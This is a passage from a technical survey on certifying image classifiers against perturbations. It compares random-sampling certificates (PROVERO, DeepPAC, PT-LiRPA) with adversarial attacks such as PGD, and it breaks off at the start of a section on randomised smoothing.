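A larger γ/L doesn't make random sampling useful when 784 pixels vary freely. No permitted perturbation is further than r from the original image, so if that image's margin is above L·r, this one measurement rules out every failure without any sampling. Random samples could help only when γ/L is below r, assuming that noise doesn't raise the margin above its value for the clean image. The cube at a corner then has probability below (1/2)^784, or about 10^−236, so no feasible number of samples is enough. With only three parameters, sampling is useful over a wide range of γ/L values below r.

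The three-parameter guarantee applies to an attacker who can only rotate and shift the picture. It doesn't cover one who can also change individual pixels, because he is searching the larger set of perturbations.

### How well can anyone bound L?

In three dimensions, the number of samples needed for a fixed γ grows with the cube of L. A bound on L that is twice the true value requires eight times as many samples, and one that is too low makes the conclusion invalid. The number of samples depends on the ratio γ/L, since multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies both γ and L by ten.

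For a linear classifier, the tester can calculate L directly from the weights. For a general neural network, computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) reviews the alternatives. The simplest is to limit how much each layer can stretch a distance and multiply those limits together. If one layer can stretch a distance by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together can stretch it by at most 6. This bound is valid, but Xu and Sivaranjani call it highly conservative. It would be exact only if, throughout the network, the direction each layer stretches most fed into the direction the next layer stretches most.

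Small overestimates also multiply across layers. In their systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) found that earlier work had used a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the sigmoid, a common function between layers, when the exact value is 1/4. The error is on the safe side, but over ten such layers it makes the product about a million times too large, which would raise the number of samples in the three-parameter calculation by a factor of about 10^18.

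Estimating L by sampling can give a value that is too low. For a smooth function, L equals the largest size of the gradient anywhere in the region, as Luo and colleagues set out, and software can compute the gradient at any chosen point. But the largest gradient among the sampled points may be smaller than the largest in the region, and Xu and Sivaranjani point out that such estimates are not strict upper bounds. If the margin drops steeply below zero in a narrow part of the region, random draws are likely to miss both the failures and the steep slope leading to them. The tester would then find no failures and underestimate L, and the two results together would seem to prove that no failures exist.

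A valid certificate therefore needs a proven upper bound on the rate of change. LipSDP, one of the more accurate methods, computes such a bound by solving a large optimisation problem over matrices. According to Xu and Sivaranjani, the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of layers. They split the problem into a sequence of small ones, so that the computation grows only linearly with depth. They also compute a *local* bound, which limits the rate of change only within a stated ball around one input. This is enough for the classifier argument because the attacker can't leave the perturbation set. When the ball is small enough, their bounds come close to the size of the gradient at its centre, which is about as good as any bound could be.

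The method is for feedforward networks, in which each layer passes its output only to the next. It uses Euclidean distance, so a tester working with a box has to convert the constant. A corner of the 784-pixel box is at a Euclidean distance of 28r from the centre, so the converted constant can be up to 28 times larger. With three parameters, the factor is at most 1.73.

Engineers can also enforce a limit on L throughout a network's training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) did this for transformers. A model trained on Shakespeare's text with L below 2 reached a validation accuracy of 60%. A model with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text with L below 10, reached 21%, compared with 39.4% for a standard baseline. Matching the baseline raised the proven bound on L to 10^264. The true value of L may be far smaller, but a tester can use only the proven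 bound. With γ and r both around 1, a bound of that size would require ε to be near 10^−264, even if only one number could vary.

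## Why can random sampling miss failures that an attacker finds easily?

Failures can be so rare under random noise that no feasible test would sample one, yet an attacker who knows which direction to perturb the input can reach them easily. This can happen even with a linear classifier.

### 784 equal weights

Suppose a classifier takes greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and its margin is a constant plus w times the sum of the 784 pixel values, where w is positive. Each pixel may change by at most r. The margin changes most, by 784·r·w, when every pixel moves by r in the same direction. Suppose the original image has a margin of half this amount, 392·r·w.

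An attacker can reduce the margin to zero, which counts as an error, by lowering every pixel by r/2, half the permitted radius. This attack is easy to find because the gradient equals w at every pixel, so a single PGD step moves them all in the right direction. Even an attacker who sees only the scores can work out every weight with 785 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel.

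The tester draws each pixel's change uniformly between −r and r. Some changes raise the margin and others lower it, so they largely cancel. The total change in the margin has a standard deviation of about 16.2·r·w, and a failure requires a drop of more than 24 standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean, gives

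P(failure) ≤ exp(−2·(392r)² / (784·(2r)²)) = e^−98, or about 3 × 10^−43.

She would need more than 10^42 draws for an even chance of seeing one failure. If she makes 688 draws and reports that V is at most 1%, her certificate is true, and V is in fact far below 1%. Recording the margins wouldn't alert her either, because the lowest of the 688 margins would typically be about 87% of the original margin.

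An attacker who moves every pixel by the full r needs the right direction for only 588 of the 784 pixels, or three quarters, so he doesn't have to find one exact perturbation. A tester who moves each pixel by +r or −r with equal probability gets the direction right for 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14. The probability that one of her samples gets at least 588 right is also at most e^−98.

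Uniform noise causes failures less often as the number of pixels grows. If the margin is again half the largest possible change, the failure rate is 25% with one pixel, 7% with three and 0.25% with ten. With ten pixels, 688 draws would include at least one failure about four times out of five. The covering calculation in the previous section had to allow for failures around the least likely corner of the perturbation set, which is where this ordinary classifier fails.

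### The square root of the dimension

Gaussian noise gives a simpler formula. Suppose the tester adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, and the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat and lies at Euclidean distance D from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part is itself normal with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of coordinates, so

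P(failure) = Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The dimension n doesn't appear in the formula, but it does affect the length of the noise, which is typically σ√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and the typical length is 388σ. A failure rate of 1% corresponds to D = 2.33σ. The typical noise vector is then about 167 times longer than the shortest successful attack.

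| Coordinates n | Typical noise length divided by D, 1% failures | The same, one failure in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 3,072 | 24 | 12 |
| 150,528 | 167 | 82 |

Verifying the lower failure rate takes about ten thousand times as many samples, but for a given σ, an attacker only has to cover twice the distance.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguishes robustness to random noise from robustness to attack for linear and quadratic classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the analysis to curved boundaries. It analyses how far one has to move from an image in a random direction before the label changes. In n dimensions, a random direction has a component of only about 1/√n towards the boundary, so this distance is about √n·D, where D is the distance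 from the image to the nearest point on the boundary.

The estimate for a single random direction is loose. With two classes and a linear classifier, one version of their theorem puts the distance between 0.31 and 33 times √n·D, with a probability of at least 70%. The theorem is much tighter for an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of k dimensions. This attacker needs a perturbation of length about √(n/k)·D. If k is 1% of n, the shortest successful perturbation is about ten times as long as it would be without the restriction, and it may still be too small to see in an image.

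Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four image networks, using subspaces with a quarter to a hundredth of the full dimension. The average measured length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. They didn't make this comparison for single random directions, the case closest to the tester's noise.

The result for curved boundaries requires that, at every point on the boundary, the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it has a radius of at least 5(n/k)·D. For a single random direction and 150,528 coordinates, this is more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. Computing this curvature for a real network is difficult, so they plotted two-dimensional slices instead. The boundaries in these slices looked nearly flat except where boundaries of different classes met. An estimate from one set of slices satisfied the condition for k = n/1,000,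 but a slice can miss bends in other directions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later covered more kinds of noise, including noise drawn uniformly from a box like the tester's.

### Noise ten times larger than the attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared random and adversarial perturbations on the same images. Using ResNet50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, they moved each correctly classified image along its gradient to try to change its label, and succeeded for 94.2% of the images. For each of these, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball with a radius ten times the length of the successful attack. Only 2.5% of the attackable images were misclassified on any draw. For each of the rest, a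 tester could have reported with 99.9% confidence that V was at most 0.35%, even though the ball contained a known failure.

They also prove that if the boundary is flat and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius R, the failure probability is at most ½(1 − D²/R²)^(n/2). For images of 3,072 numbers and R = 10D, this bound is about one in ten million, so 2,000 draws should expose at most 0.02% of images. In a typical two-class task on CIFAR-10, however, the draws exposed 40.57% of the attackable test images. The boundary may have been closer than the recorded distance, because the attack followed a single gradient direction, and it may also have been curved. The flat model explains why random noise misses so much, but its exact probabilities are unreliable.

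The effect also depends on how far typical inputs lie from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which each class fills half of a ball and the halves meet along their flat faces. As n grows, most points end up within about 1/√n of the boundary. The part of the noise that points towards the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so random noise still causes failures. Noise a tenth as long as the ball's radius changes the label of about 3% of points, however large n is. A classifier whose boundary stays a fixed distance from typical inputs is safer than this one, but sampling is much less likely to reveal the attacks that still work on it.

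### Predicting attacks from errors in noise

If boundaries were flat, a tester could measure the failure rate under Gaussian noise and use it to calculate the distance to the nearest failure. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tried this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies failed, which predicts a failure at distance 2.33σ. They then used PGD to search for the nearest failure. For most images, the distance they found was close to the prediction. The largest deviations came from an adversarially trained network, where the failures PGD found were farther away than predicted.

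They also give an example in which an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph (σ = 0.08) as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so a tester who looked only at the poodle errors would have overestimated the safe distance by a factor of ten.

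The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues allows a newer check, although it reports accuracy rather than distances. The table compares four ways of training the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise column gives average accuracy under noise, as in the first section, but for a radius of 0.12, nearly four times the 8/255 used there. AutoAttack is a standard set of different attacks.

| Training | Uniform noise, radius 0.12 | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
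|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.07% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 70.48% | 0.05% | 0.0% |
| On the worst of 20 random draws | 68.27% | 33.45% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 94.85% | 49.46% | 46.34% |

The adversarially trained network is best in every column, which fits the idea that resistance to attack and resistance to noise go together. Among the other three networks, however, the noise score is a poor guide to the attack score.

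In the linear model with equal weights on 3,072 input numbers, if uniform noise of radius r causes failure 1% of the time, an attacker can cause failure by changing each number by only 2.4% of r. If the failure rate under noise falls to one in a million, the attacker needs 5% of r. A very large improvement under noise may therefore make almost no difference to an attacker who can change each number by up to r.

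### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The link between errors in noise and nearby failures can also be proved without assuming a flat boundary, but the theorem bounds the distance to a failure from noisy copies of the image, not from the image itself. Suppose a Gaussian perturbation of the image causes a failure with probability μ, where μ is below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest failure is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For a given μ, the noisy copies are furthest from failures when the boundary is flat. At μ = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of a failure, and at least 99% lie within 4.65σ.

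Ford and colleagues ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that five networks were already close to this limit. Attacks on noisy images can therefore become much harder only if the error rate in noise falls, and that rate is hard to reduce. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images.

The original image lies about σ√n from a typical noisy copy, so under the theorem, the original can be much further from any failure than the copy is. Suppose the classifier fails everywhere outside a large sphere centred on the original image and nowhere inside it. With n = 3,072 and a radius of 57.1σ, 1% of noisy copies fall outside the sphere. Typical noisy copies lie about 55.4σ from the centre and within 2σ of a failure, as the inequality requires. An attacker who starts from the original image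 must move 57.1σ to reach a failure, compared with 2.33σ if the boundary were flat and the failure rate were still 1%.

The nearest failure can also be much closer than in the flat case, because a tiny pocket of failures right next to the original image adds almost nothing to μ. With a 1% failure rate, the nearest failure can therefore be at any distance from almost zero to 57.1σ. Even a failure rate of zero would rule out only failure sets with positive probability.

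The inequality would apply to clean inputs directly if those inputs were themselves spread evenly through a high-dimensional space. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, describes this case for data on a sphere, where a small neighbourhood of the error set can cover most of the sphere. On a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, errors on 1% of the surface put at least half of all points within about 0.042 of an error, although two random points are typically 1.41 apart. Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so for them this is only an analogy. (Randomised smoothing uses the same Gaussian geometry to obtain worst-case guarantees, but for a classifier that votes over noisy copies.)

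### One failing draw is enough

Sampling is much better at refuting worst-case robustness than at proving it. If one draw from inside the perturbation set fails, the tester has found an adversarial example and needs no confidence level, assumption about curvature or bound on L.

Gaussian noise can fall outside the permitted set, so a tester who uses it has to compare two probabilities. If the noise is more likely to cause a failure than to exceed the permitted distance r, some failures must lie within r. This holds for a boundary of any shape. If the boundary is nearly flat, an attacker will find a failure much closer to the original input than the ones the tester sampled.

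A high error rate in noise is therefore a useful warning. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet that other researchers had already broken, and none of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A quick noise test could have raised doubts about them before anyone designed an attack. But a poor score in noise does not always mean that small attacks succeed. One adversarially trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, withstands small changes to every pixel, apparently by rounding pixels towards black or white. Under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. Noise that large goes well beyond the small changes the network was trained to withstand, so errors under it are weak evidence of errors closer to the original image.

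## Do attacks find failures inside regions that sampling has certified?

Attacks do find failures inside regions that sampling has certified, and how often depends on what the tester records from the samples. A tester who counts only passes and failures can certify a radius so large that a standard attack succeeds well within it. Fitting a simple model to the scores gives much smaller radii, and the same attack has mostly found no failures inside them.

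### Counting failures with PROVERO

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that tests only the failure rate. The user supplies an image, a radius, a permitted failure rate ε and a tolerance. PROVERO draws random perturbations within that radius and counts the errors. It returns "yes" if the failure rate is at most ε and "no" if the rate is above ε plus the tolerance, with at most a β chance of a wrong result in each case. Either result is acceptable for rates in between, so a "yes" means only that the failure rate is at most ε plus the tolerance.

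PROVERO saves samples by trying easy comparisons first. Suppose ε is 10%, the tolerance is 0.1%, β is 0.01 and the true failure rate is 30%. Telling a rate of 10% from one of 10.1% takes about 4.6 million draws, but telling a rate below 15% from one above 25% takes only 875. PROVERO starts with rates that are far apart and halves the distance between them until a test is decisive. In this example, it returns "no" after 4,246 draws.

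PROVERO uses only a network's outputs, so it works on networks that are too large for most formal verifiers. Baluta and colleagues ran it on 38 networks, the largest with about 50 million hidden units. They compared it with ERAN, a formal verifier that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs over the whole perturbation set. On the 33 smaller networks, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once the radius passed 0.05, or about 13/255. PROVERO gave a definite result in more than 95% of all the cases where ERAN was inconclusive on these networks. ERAN ran out of time on all five large networks.

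They also propose a measure called *adversarial hardness*, the largest radius at which PROVERO still returns "yes" for a failure rate of 0.1%. They compared it with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded, using 25 images per network. The attacks were PGD and Carlini–Wagner, a gradient method that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The average correlation was 0.858 with PGD and 0.844 with Carlini–Wagner, but only 0.58 and 0.49 for Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network.

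A high correlation means that images that are hard to break with noise also tend to be hard to attack, but the two radii can still differ greatly. For the linear classifier with 784 equal weights, the radius at which uniform noise causes 0.1% failures is about 16 times the radius at which an attacker succeeds. That ratio is the same for every image, so the correlation would be perfect, yet every region certified at the larger radius would contain failures that a single gradient step could find. Baluta and colleagues caution that adversarial hardness is not the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They recommend using it alongside specific attacks to compare two networks, and the correlations support that use.

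### Fitting a model to the scores with DeepPAC

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, keep more of the information in each sample. Their tool, DeepPAC, records the scores as well as the label. For each wrong label i, let Δ_i(x) be that label's score minus the correct label's score at input x. The classifier is right as long as every Δ_i is negative. DeepPAC approximates each Δ_i by an affine function, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of the input numbers. It chooses the constants and weights, written together as c_i, by solving this scenario program:

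minimise λ, subject to −λ ≤ c_i·x − Δ_i(x) ≤ λ for every sampled x and every wrong label i.

λ is the largest fitting error over the samples. Every constraint is linear in the unknowns, even if the network is highly nonlinear, because x and Δ_i(x) are known once the tester has her samples. By the scenario theorem, with confidence 1 − β, the fitted functions are within λ of the true ones for a new random perturbation with probability at least 1 − ε.

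DeepPAC then finds the worst case of the fitted model, which is easy because the model is affine. It raises each input number by r if the corresponding coefficient is positive and lowers it by r otherwise. If the largest fitted value plus λ is negative for every wrong label, DeepPAC reports that the network is robust.

Li and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two labels. With four unknowns (three coefficients and λ), ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001 require the 2,182 samples calculated in the section on scenario optimisation. The fitted function is −22.41 + 2.80x₁ − 9.10x₂, with λ = 9.82. Its largest value is −10.51, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Adding λ gives −0.69, just low enough for a certificate. Their plot along one edge of the square marks in red where the true Δ differs from the fit by more than λ. The theorem allows such differences on up to 1% of the region.

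For realistic inputs the full program is too large. A classifier for 28 by 28 pixel digits has nine wrong labels and 785 coefficients for each, or about 7,000 unknowns. Even with ε at 40%, Li and colleagues ended up with more than 630,000 constraints and ran out of memory at 10 gigabytes. With ε at 1%, the program would need about 1.4 million samples. They use three shortcuts:

- They fit each wrong label separately. Afterwards they hold all the coefficients fixed, draw fresh samples and find one λ that covers every label. Since λ is then the only unknown, 1,582 samples are enough by their formula.
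- They make a rough first fit, pick out the largest coefficients and refit only those on new samples. With 8,000 new samples at ε = 1%, they can refit up to 32 coefficients.
- For large photographs, they divide the image into 32 by 32 squares of 7 by 7 pixels, and all pixels of one colour in a square share a coefficient. They then split the most important quarter of the squares into smaller ones and repeat.

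The shortcuts may worsen the fit, but they don't invalidate the guarantee, because DeepPAC computes λ from fresh samples after fixing the coefficients. A poor fit produces a large λ, so DeepPAC certifies a smaller radius or none.

### Twelve networks, two sampling tools and PGD

Li and colleagues compared DeepPAC with PROVERO on twelve networks trained on the MNIST digits. Both tools used ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, and each searched for the largest radius it could certify around an image. ERAN gave a lower limit on the true safe radius by proving that no smaller perturbation causes a failure. PGD gave an upper limit by finding a perturbation that causes one.

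PROVERO's radius was above the PGD limit in most cases, and often above 100/255, so an attacker could find failures well inside the certified regions. These failures don't contradict the certificates, which allow failures on about 1% of the region. The size of the gap isn't surprising, because in the linear example, uniform noise with a 1% failure rate has a radius about 21 times larger than the attack needs. At that ratio, a certified radius of 100/255 would correspond to an attack radius of about 5/255.

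DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between the ERAN and PGD limits. Radii in that interval are plausible but unconfirmed, since PGD found no failures within them but another attack might. Any DeepPAC radius above the PGD limit encloses a known failure.

The attack was not especially strong. Li and colleagues used a standard library's default settings, with 40 iterations and a step of 3.3% of the radius. A pixel can therefore move by at most 1.32 times the radius, while the perturbation set is twice the radius across. More steps, more random starts or a different attack might have found failures at smaller radii, and some of DeepPAC's results might then have exceeded the limit.

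PGD alone can overstate a network's robustness. In PRBench, the network trained on the worst of 20 random draws classified a third of the images correctly under PGD but none under AutoAttack. The overstatement may be smaller for the twelve MNIST networks, but the PGD results alone can't show this.

Li and colleagues estimated how many of 100 images were robust on three CIFAR-10 networks, at radii from 2/255 to 8/255. The share of images that the PGD attack failed to break gave an upper limit, and the share that ERAN could verify gave a lower one. ERAN could verify very little at 4/255 or above. DeepPAC's estimate lay between the two limits. PROVERO's estimate hardly changed as the radius grew and was higher than the upper limit, which means it counted some images as robust that PGD had broken.

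The largest test used two ResNet50 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet. At a radius of 4/255, with ten possible labels, DeepPAC certified 30 of 50 images for one network and 29 for the other. PGD found an adversarial example for only one image per network, so about 20 images per network had neither a certificate nor a successful attack. With all 1,000 labels, the number of certified images fell to 10 and 6. Li and colleagues merged all the wrong labels into a single score difference to keep the calculation manageable, and an affine function fits that merged difference less well.

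### Why the fit helps, and what it cannot exclude

The fitted model lets the tester draw conclusions about perturbations that random sampling never reaches. In the linear example, random perturbations almost never lower most of the pixels together, so a tester who only counts failures learns nothing about that attack. But the scores of 785 such perturbations are enough to determine all 784 weights. DeepPAC would fit the scores exactly, with λ = 0, and calculate the effect of lowering every pixel at once, so its certified radius would be the true one. Many networks are close to affine within a small perturbation set, which probably explains most of DeepPAC's advantage over PROVERO.

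The same calculation can produce attacks, because the perturbation that maximises the fitted model is a candidate adversarial example that the tester can try on the real network. Li and colleagues did this with Baidu's commercial image-recognition service, which returns labels and scores but does not reveal its network. With 49,600 samples, they couldn't certify the label of a dandelion photograph within a radius of 5/255. When they applied the fitted model's worst perturbation to the photograph, the service's top label changed to "sky".

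However, the guarantee covers the fit only for random perturbations, and DeepPAC relies on the fit at a corner of the perturbation set, where random perturbations almost never fall. A small change to the linear example shows what can go wrong. Suppose moving one pixel by r changes the margin by 1 and the original margin is 1,000. Lowering all 784 pixels by r would then leave a margin of 216. Now suppose the margin falls twice as fast once the total change is below −200, which one extra neuron can cause. A random perturbation gets that far with probability below one in 100 billion.

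Every sample would therefore lie on the straight part. DeepPAC would fit the samples perfectly, with λ = 0, and certify the whole set with a margin of 216. The true minimum is 1,000 − 200 − 2 × 584 = −368, so the network fails. PGD would find the failure easily, because the gradient points the same way before and after the bend. The certificate would still hold in the theorem's sense, since V is far below 1%.

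Li and colleagues prove that passing DeepPAC's test implies V ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β. PROVERO reaches the same kind of conclusion, but with a less strict test. DeepPAC's stricter test makes a certified region less likely to contain failures in practice, but it does not give a worst-case guarantee. That would require a limit on how far the network can depart from the fitted model between samples, and such limits are hard to use in high dimensions, as the earlier section on worst-case failures explains.

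Lowering ε would not help much. In tests on five CIFAR-10 images and three networks, raising ε from 1% to 10% changed the certified radius by at most 1/255. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the affine fit works well. The radius may also change little because fitting errors on random perturbations of a high-dimensional input tend to be similar in size, so a few more or fewer extreme draws barely change λ. λ would then be stable even if there were a sharp bend near a corner.

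### Enclosing the outputs

*Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) draws a boundary around the network's outputs, whereas DeepPAC models how scores depend on the input. The tester chooses a family of shapes, such as ellipses with a fixed orientation and proportions. She runs the network on random inputs and solves a scenario program for a shape that contains every sampled output and stays as far as possible inside a region she considers safe. She can also add a penalty for size, because without it the program may return an enormous shape that lies inside the safe region.

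The number of samples needed depends on how many numbers define the shape. In the first example, a small network has five inputs and two outputs, so the ellipse is defined by three numbers, two for its centre and one for its size. With ε = 10% and β = 0.00001, 291 samples are enough. The resulting ellipse contains at least 90% of random outputs, and every point in it is safe.

A second example shows why it helps to consider safety while choosing the shape. The smallest circle that encloses the sampled outputs extends outside the safe region, although none of the network's possible outputs are unsafe. A slightly larger circle, centered elsewhere, encloses the same outputs and stays within the safe region. An engineer who chose the smallest circle first and checked safety afterwards would have rejected a safe network.

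Anderson and Sojoudi didn't run an attack on either network, but their definitions show what an attack could find. The *safety level* of an output is a number that is negative when the output is unsafe. They define the deterministic robustness level as the minimum safety level over all permitted inputs, and the probabilistic robustness level as the highest value that a random input's safety level meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − ε. Their method gives a lower bound on the probabilistic level. The deterministic level is also no higher than the probabilistic level, so the bound may be above or below the deterministic level. If the bound is above it, an attacker can reach outputs less safe than any point in the certified shape.

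In high dimensions, attacks are likely to find failures inside regions that sampling has certified. Random samples barely lower the margin of the 784-pixel linear classifier, and a shape fitted around the sampled outputs does not show how the output would change if all the pixels moved together. DeepPAC could calculate that change exactly for this classifier, but it would need at least 785 samples to fit its 785 coefficients.

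### Sampled ranges inside a formal verifier

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, add sampling to linear relaxation, a method that would otherwise give a proof. The ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Given bounds l and u on the input, a verifier can enclose the ReLU between two straight lines over that range. Combining these lines through all the layers gives a linear lower bound on the margin, the kind that PROVEN starts from. If the minimum of this bound is positive, it rules out failures.

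The lines are closer together when the range from l to u is narrow, but proven ranges tend to widen with each layer. PT-LiRPA, the method of Marzari and colleagues, replaces these proven ranges with ones estimated from random perturbations. It starts with the lowest and highest values seen at each neuron, which give a range that is never wider than the true one and is usually narrower. If an attacker pushes a neuron's input above the estimated u, the ReLU's output exceeds the line meant to be its upper bound, and the final bound may be wrong.

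They offer two guarantees. The weaker one says that, with a chosen confidence, the linear bound holds for at least a fraction R of the perturbation set. Like the other certificates in this section, it allows failures on the remainder. The stronger one is meant to hold for every perturbation in the set. To get it, they widen each range by a correction from extreme value theory, which estimates how far the true minimum or maximum may lie beyond the most extreme sampled values.

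The "99% confidence" in their results refers to this second guarantee. It is the probability over the random samples (1 − β) that the widened ranges contain every value the neurons can take, not the share of perturbations that are safe. If the extreme values follow the mathematical form the theory assumes and the sample is large enough to estimate it, an attacker would have at most a 1% chance of facing a false certificate.

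A worked example from Marzari and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. It has only two inputs, one between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 3, and uses 10,000 samples. The first neuron adds twice the first input to the second, so its true maximum is 7. The highest sampled value is 6.97, and the corrected value is 6.99, still too low. Applying the same correction directly to the network's output gives a maximum of 18.83, below the true maximum of 18.9. Marzari and colleagues cite this second shortfall as a reason to use the sampled ranges only within a linear relaxation. The relaxation adds slack, and the final upper bound of 24.3 is well above the true maximum.

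With many inputs, the shortfall can be much larger. For a neuron with 784 equal weights, the highest of 350,000 random values is typically only about a tenth of the way from the middle of the range to its true maximum. The correction depends on an exponent that describes how quickly values become rare near the extreme. For this neuron the true exponent is 784, but the correction formula would typically estimate it at about 3, because no sample comes near the corner that produces the maximum. The theory is exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and 350,000 is far too few here.

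A separate difficulty is that the guaranteed confidence for a whole network falls as the number of neurons grows. If each end of each neuron's range may be wrong with probability p, a network with m neurons has a confidence of at least 1 − 2mp. For two layers of 1,024 neurons, reaching 99% requires p to be about 2.4 in a million. On a network of this size, Marzari and colleagues found that their bounds became looser than those of a standard worst-case method once 1 − p rose above 0.995. This is hard to reconcile with their report of radii about 1.6 times larger than that method's on the same network at a total confidence of 99%. In another experiment, they set p = 0.01 and describe the result as 99% confident, but for 2,048 neurons the formula then gives no guarantee.

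Some evidence also supports the method. For one perturbed image and the same two-layer network, the PT-LiRPA bounds contained the exact calculated range of all ten outputs and were tighter than the worst-case method's. The verifier also runs PGD before and during its calculation and returns "not robust" if the attack succeeds, so every region it certifies has withstood at least that attack. Across seven MNIST and CIFAR networks, with ten images each, its average certified radii were 1.6 to 3.6 times those of CROWN, an early worst-case method. It is unknown how much of that increase would survive a stronger attack.

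### Training on random perturbations

A developer can also use random perturbations during training, hoping that the network will resist chosen ones too. In 2022, Robey and colleagues proposed an influential version called *probabilistically robust learning*. They argued that adversarial training, which targets the worst perturbation in the set, is overly conservative and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs too much. Their method lets the developer disregard a small share of perturbations and reduces the loss level that only this share exceeds. Because that level is hard to optimise directly, they instead optimised the average loss over the worst share of random draws.

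An attacker would look for the perturbations that this objective disregards. In the PRBench results in the previous section, training on random noise gave almost no protection against PGD or AutoAttack. Even training on the worst of 20 random draws, which seems closer to what an attacker does, gave no protection against AutoAttack. In the linear model with 3,072 equal weights, the worst of 20 uniform draws lowers the margin by only about 2% as much as an attacker could at the same radius, and the worst of a million draws by only about 5%. A network can therefore learn to handle the worst random draws without being trained on anything like a real attack, which may explain the PRBench results.

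Probabilistic adversarial training searches for harmful perturbations but gives less weight to the most extreme ones. Its accuracy under PGD was about 70% of that of standard adversarial training, a loss of nearly four points under attack for every point it gained under noise.

### When a worst-case test is too strict

Many disturbances don't come from an attacker. Anderson and Sojoudi argue that random uncertainty often describes reality better than worst-case uncertainty, and that requiring zero failures is too strict for many applications. Marzari and colleagues object that a worst-case verifier rejects a region with a single bad input, such as a change to one pixel, just as it rejects a region full of failures. Baluta and colleagues add that safety standards for self-driving cars could require a low enough failure rate for the perception system, which a test like theirs could check.

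A worst-case radius can be much smaller than the range in which failures are rare. Baluta and colleagues tested PixelDP, a network that adds random noise to its own calculations and has a worst-case radius for each image. At five times that radius, PROVERO still certified a failure rate below 1%. If sensor noise of that size is the only disturbance, rejecting the network because of its worst-case radius would mean losing a usable system.

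The argument works only if the tester samples from something close to the real disturbance. All the comparisons with attacks in this section used uniform noise, in which every pixel changes independently, whereas fog or a dirty lens changes many pixels together. The permitted failure rate also has to suit the application. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a failure rate of 0.1% would allow 108 errors an hour. That may be acceptable if the system combines many frames before acting, but probably not if a single error can trigger the brakes.

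Failure rates can also matter for security if the system decides by majority vote over noisy copies of each input. Baluta and colleagues compare two classifiers near the same image. The first has no failures close to the image but fails on most of the surrounding region, while the second has a failure close by but is right almost everywhere else. Without voting, an attacker would prefer to face the second classifier. Under a majority vote, though, the first mislabels the image, while the second labels it correctly.

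## When can random samples certify every perturbation in a set?

If a system decides by majority vote over noisy copies of each input, random samples can support a guarantee against every perturbation within some radius. The guarantee applies to the voting system, and the original network may still be easy to attack. To keep the original network, a tester can instead draw images at random and have a verifier check the whole perturbation set around each one. Neither method needs a random draw to land near the attacker's perturbation, so both avoid the exponential growth in samples that makes Lipschitz covering impractical for images.

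### Voting over noisy copies

The voting method is called randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. To label an image x, the system adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times. It outputs the label that f returns most often. The *smoothed classifier* g is the ideal version, which always outputs the label that f is most likely to return under the noise. PixelDP, the network that PROVERO tested in the previous section, was an early form of the method with a smaller guaranteed radius.

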